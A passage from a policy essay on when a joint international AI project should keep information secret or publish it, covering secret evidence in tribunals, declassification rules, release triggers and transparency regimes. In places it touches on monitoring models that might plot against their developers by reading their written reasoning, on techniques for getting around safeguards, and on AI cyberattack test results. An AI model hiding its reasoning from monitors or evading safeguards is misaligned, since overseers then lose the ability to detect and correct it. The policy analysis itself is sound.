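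The rule gave the judges less control over the trial. In the case against the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević, the prosecutor wanted to call a government official as a witness under the rule. According to ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Slobodan Milosevic*, a lawyer assisting the judges objected that the rule shouldn't "allow a third party to control the admission of evidence". The trial judges held that the rule didn't cover this witness, but the appeals judges found their reading too narrow, as ICTY's *Public Version of the Confidential Decision on the Interpretation and Application* records. The trial judges could still exclude evidence if fairness clearly required it.

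In 2008 the International Criminal Court, which has similar rules, halted its first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents by promising to keep them secret. Some might have helped Lubanga's defence, but the suppliers, mainly the UN, wouldn't let even the judges read them. The trial started in 2009, after the suppliers agreed to let the judges see the documents.

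A joint project should treat confidential warnings as leads. It could use the American warning to decide where to look, for example by checking which files the engineer had copied. If it wants to defend the dismissal with the warning itself, the judges and the special advocate must be able to read it. The engineer must learn at least where and when the meeting supposedly took place, so that she can show she was somewhere else. If the United States refuses to allow this, the project has to prove its case with other evidence. If it can't, the judges could award her compensation without making the project readmit someone it believes to be a spy.

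### When the project refuses

Ignoring withheld evidence worked in *Kadi II* because the Commission needed the evidence to win. In the engineer's case, the project may hold the only email that proves her right. If the judges just ignore whatever the project withholds, it has good reason to withhold that email. When a party refuses to give the EU's General Court a security document it has asked for, Article 105 requires the court only to take formal note of the refusal.

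Under Rule 44F of the European Court of Human Rights, which took effect in October 2023, either side can ask to keep a highly sensitive document from the other. Three judges who aren't deciding the case handle the request and help look for a compromise, such as a summary. If that fails and the document is essential, the judges deciding the case may use it in whatever form the party holding it has agreed to supply. If they don't have the document, they may draw any conclusions they consider appropriate, including that it would have hurt the case of the party that withheld it.

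A joint project's court should have the same power, and should use it more readily against the project than against an individual, because the project holds nearly all the documents. The court should also require the project to prove its reasons for dismissing anyone who had recently spoken to inspectors.

Judges can't draw conclusions from a document they have never heard of, but the inspectors can check the project's registers and decision memos and tell the court whether a relevant document exists. They can also check a summary against the original. But they shouldn't repeat what staff told them in private interviews unless the staff agree, or fewer people will talk to them.

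## When should the information become public?

Judges and inspectors can work with secret documents, but voters, outside scientists and most of the people a project might harm never see them. The founders therefore also have to decide when to make each secret public.

Most of a joint project's information should become public within months or a few years. It should be released after an agreed event, such as fixing a weakness, or on a fixed date if that event never happens. The weights are the main exception and should have no release date.

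### Twenty-five years, thirty years or never

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), American officials who classify a document must also choose a date or event that will end its secrecy. If they can't name one within 10 years, the document stays secret for 10 years, or up to 25 if the subject is sensitive enough. Records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the 25th year, even if nobody has reviewed them.

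Agency heads can exempt information for nine reasons. For example, releasing it might expose an intelligence source, weaken American codes or help somebody build weapons of mass destruction. Most exemptions end after 50 years. The names of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for 75 years, or longer if an appeals panel agrees.

The order leaves nuclear weapon data to a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Under that law, information about how to design a bomb or make its fuel is secret as soon as somebody writes it down, and it stays secret indefinitely unless officials declassify it.

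The EU opens its institutions' archives after 30 years. The institutions have to review their classified documents by the 25th year, and review whatever they keep secret at least every five years after that.

The rule for publishing opinions of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court depends on what they contain rather than how old they are. Since 2015, intelligence officials have had to review every opinion that includes a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as they can. In 2024 Congress gave them 180 days to finish each review. A joint project's court needs a similar rule, because a ruling on what the treaty means also affects people who weren't part of the case.

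Automatic release has worked less well than it sounds. According to David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, President Clinton ordered the rapid release of huge numbers of records in 1995, but later orders pushed back the deadlines and added exemptions, and the public received relatively few high-level records.

The American order would also count a joint project's files as "foreign government information", which includes anything the United States produces under a joint arrangement that requires secrecy. Officials can keep such information secret past 25 years if its release would seriously harm relations with another government or break a treaty. If the founders' treaty required secrecy and gave no end date, they could probably keep most of the project's files secret for 50 years, so the treaty has to set the release dates.

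The founders could, however, copy the order's process for records that contain several agencies' secrets. The national declassification centre asks each agency whether it objects to release, and an agency that doesn't decide within a year loses its right to object. The nine founders could set themselves a 30-day deadline instead.

### How long an AI secret lasts

A wait of 25 years makes sense for the name of a spy whose family is still alive, but AI secrets age much faster. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated in 2026 that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. After t months with a doubling time of d months, it has grown by a factor of

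2^(t/d),

which is six to eight after one year and at least 10,000 after five. Nobody should count on the trend lasting that long. But even if each doubling took eight months, the factor after five years would be about 180.

Under the usual American classification periods, test results would stay secret until they had little practical use. In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Unless officials set an earlier date, the 10-year default would keep results from 2026 secret until 2036.

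It also matters how soon others have the same capability. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of this. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or six months on a stricter test. Its estimate for 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

The real gap is probably larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For cyberattacks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A newer figure, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October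 2026, is 6 to 7 months.

These figures are measured from a closed model's release, but its developer has the capability earlier. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed that companies typically announce a capability three to nine months after they first have it. With Epoch's four months added, a capability secret would last roughly 7 to 13 months.

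A joint project with a monopoly would change this. Suppose it trained a model with 10^28 operations while everyone else kept to Forethought's limit of 10^27. The others would have to match it with a tenth of the computing. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the others would catch up in about two years, since 3^2.1 ≈ 10. Catching up would take longer if the project kept its own algorithms secret, and much less time if somebody stole them.

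### Dates and events

A release trigger is a date or event, fixed in advance, at which somebody must review or publish a secret. Nobody can argue about whether a date has arrived, but a date that the founders choose in 2027 depends on a guess about AI in 2030. An event can be tied more closely to the danger, but it may never happen, and somebody has to decide whether it has happened.

American agencies that want to keep a record classified for more than 25 years must name a release date or "a specific and independently verifiable event". "When it is no longer sensitive" wouldn't qualify. In a joint project, the inspectors could verify that the event had happened.

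For example, the project's model carried out the attack on the copied power company network in 14 of 40 attempts. Inspectors could run the same test on the best open model every three months. Once the open model succeeds about as often, publishing the project's transcripts would help defenders and give attackers little they couldn't get from the open model. Under a monopoly, open models might take years to catch up, so the transcripts also need a review date.

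A rival's progress should not trigger the release of instructions for making a dangerous virus. Immunizing people against a new virus takes much longer than repairing software on a network, and every additional copy makes the instructions easier to find. The project should treat them like the design of a nuclear weapon and never release them automatically.

If information about a flaw is to become public once the flaw is repaired, publication should wait until users have installed the repair, not just until engineers have written it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them.

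Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, bases publication on both the repair of a flaw and a deadline. It normally gives the manufacturer 90 days to repair the flaw, and users another 30 to install the repair. If there is no repair after 90 days, it publishes the details anyway. The threat of publication makes manufacturers work faster, but a joint project shouldn't use it for a flaw that could shut down a hospital.

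Tricks for getting around a model's safeguards become much less useful once the model is retired, unless its successor has the same safeguards. They should become public when the last model with those safeguards is retired.

For a joint project, the triggers might look like this:

| | What becomes public | Event | Date if the event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing automatically | Open models can do everything the old model can, which leads to a review | None |
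| Capability results | The finding and an outline of the method | First use of the model, including inside the project | Three months after the test |
| Hazardous detail of cyber tests | Transcripts and attack code | Users have installed the repairs, and open models do as well on the test | Review every year |
| Incident records | The cause and the corrective action | Inspectors confirm that the repair works | Six months, without details of anything still unrepaired |
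| Compute logs | Exact totals, then a list of jobs | Somebody outside the project completes a larger training run | Two years |
| Deliberation records | Decision memos with dissents, then transcripts | Retirement of the model | One year for memos, five for transcripts |

The five-year delay for transcripts follows the Federal Reserve's practice. The other dates are judgements that the founders should revise as they learn how quickly the secrets become less sensitive. Some parts of a record need to stay secret for longer. The defences of a data centre should not be published until it closes, and governments' private opinions of each other could wait the usual 25 or 30 years.

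A model's weights can become harmless once open models overtake it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 on Epoch's index of capabilities, and DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, scored 133, so publishing GPT-4's weights now would probably give attackers very little. But if no open model overtakes the project's models, their weights may never be safe to publish. Old weights may also contain secret training data or reveal weaknesses that a newer model shares.

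Nobody can undo a release of weights, as UK AISI points out, so the founders should have to vote on each release. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights immediately, so historians could later check whether a released file was the original.

Managers will sometimes want to delay a release because it would embarrass them. The American order forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or to conceal a breach of the law. The official who supervises classification can require an agency to declassify a document, though the agency can appeal to the president. A joint project's inspectorate should have the same power, and the project's court should hear appeals.

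### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project would publish nearly everything immediately. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. The proposal, *AI 2040*, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. Both governments monitor the research, but companies still own the data centres, so it isn't a joint project.

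Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare four regimes, partly by whether outsiders could criticise a safety case, which is a written argument that an AI system is safe enough to use.

| | What happens to the research | Algorithmic advances that leak | Can outsiders criticise safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all of it is public | About 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors see it and publish redacted reports, and researchers go home at night | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
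| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside | About 14% | No |
| Shutdown | Large-scale research stops | No new advances to leak | No new safety cases to criticise |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and Kokotajlo's team say they aren't security experts. A joint project with resident inspectors and edited reports would be a form of filtered transparency, so if the guesses are right, nearly half of its algorithmic advances would leak anyway, mainly through researchers who remember them.

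Total research transparency keeps the weights, the activations and some of the training data in guarded data centres. The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. People bid for a share of that, and a copy of everything they take out goes into a free public database. Anyone can also buy computing time at the research site and experiment on half-trained models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

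This is a serious alternative to tiered disclosure because it would remove much of the need to decide who sees what. A judge, a Dutch parliamentarian and a newspaper could read the same training records. Kokotajlo's team expect several other benefits:

- Officials could get advice from more people. When only insiders know about a new training method, most of the experts on it work for the developer that wants to use it.
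- Cheating would be harder. A developer might learn what a few overworked auditors check, but it can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for in public logs.
- Developers would have less to gain from risky methods. For example, a model that reasons in numbers instead of words might be more capable but harder to monitor. A developer that can keep the method secret has a reason to persuade its auditors that it is safe. If rivals can copy the method immediately, it has much less reason to develop it.
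- It would be hard to train a model to serve a particular government or company secretly. Auditors might share a political bias with the developer and ignore it, but published training records would let others find it.

They accept the leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects elsewhere. They also think that keeping algorithms from the most capable intelligence services is extremely difficult, so a secretive regime would lose many of them anyway. A secret project would also have few chips. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million. The United States and China would also limit the development of new algorithms and steer companies towards advances that are difficult to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks.

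The plan's proponents admit that developers might avoid research that could make them look bad in public, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan.

Readers of *AI 2040* also objected that the founders of such a regime couldn't change their minds, because nobody can make a published algorithm secret again, and that new techniques might make existing open models dangerous without anyone needing a large secret data centre. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a point in the scenario when a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. Everybody sees the breakthrough and starts arguing about whether to allow it, but the plan has no procedure for settling the dispute, whereas a joint project would at least have voting rules.

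### Public capabilities, secret weights

In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo proposed a middle position in which the public would know what the latest models can do and could criticise the people making the decisions. Outside scientists could study the models and challenge the safety case, but terrorists wouldn't get the weights.

He suggested that companies do the following:

- Publish their best internal test scores once their models reach a set level.
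- Let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model that the company uses internally, under heavy monitoring.
- Publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

His main worry about secret development is that a few dozen people would have to judge whether the most capable models are safe, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He guesses that his measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case.

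Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to learn a lot through spying. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Most of this would fit a joint project that uses tiers of access. The public would get the findings and the safety case early, while the logs and hazardous details stayed with the inspectors. But a good safety case may depend on a secret. Suppose the project argues that it would notice a model plotting against it because the model writes down its reasoning. Critics can't assess that claim without knowing something about the model's architecture, which may be what the project most wants to hide.

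One commenter on the essay doubted that publicity would spread power at all, since whoever chooses a model's goals would still control it. Public knowledge of a model's capabilities wouldn't give anyone a vote, but it would let a parliament object before deployment instead of finding out afterwards.

### What secrecy buys

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) advocates a tightly secured programme. It argues that developers can't add security at the last minute because essential infrastructure takes years to build. It also recommends making the project part of a counterintelligence effort that disrupts similar projects by adversaries. Publishing the algorithms would give those adversaries much of what the security was supposed to protect.

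Secrecy also gives defenders more time. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can use the best models to prepare, before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. If the algorithms were public from the start, open developers would need only enough chips and data to catch up, and the gap would probably shrink. The founders can still publish later anything they withhold at first.

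Nobody knows the numbers that determine whether this outweighs the benefits of openness. Suppose the chance of a disaster caused by somebody outside the project is proportional to the share of algorithmic advances that leak, and would be 10% if they all leaked. Given the AI Futures Project's guesses about leakage, the chance would be 6.7% under total transparency, 4.7% under filtered transparency and 1.4% under algorithmic security. Total transparency would then be safer than filtered transparency if outside scrutiny cut the risk of a disaster caused by the project itself by more than 2 percentage points, and safer than algorithmic security if it cut that risk by more than 5.3 points.

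If outsiders have too few chips to do much with the algorithms, the 10% might be 1%, and scrutiny would be worth the leaks even if it reduced the project's own risk only slightly. If leaked techniques could make existing open models dangerous, the 10% might be 50%, and scrutiny would have to cut the project's own risk by ten percentage points to justify moving from filtered to total transparency.

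The leakage estimates matter too, and the founders could improve them, for example by asking former researchers to write down, in a secure room, as much of a secret method as they remember. The value of scrutiny is harder to measure. METR's testers found weaknesses at Anthropic that its staff had missed, but this doesn't show how much more 10,000 outsiders would find.

When to publish also depends on who belongs to the project. In *AI 2040*, China is part of the agreement and lets the United States monitor its data centres, so the main worry is a small secret project with few chips. In Forethought's plan, China isn't one of the nine founders. Publishing algorithms would give them to a rival state with large data centres, and the project's inspectors would have no way under the plan to see how China used them.
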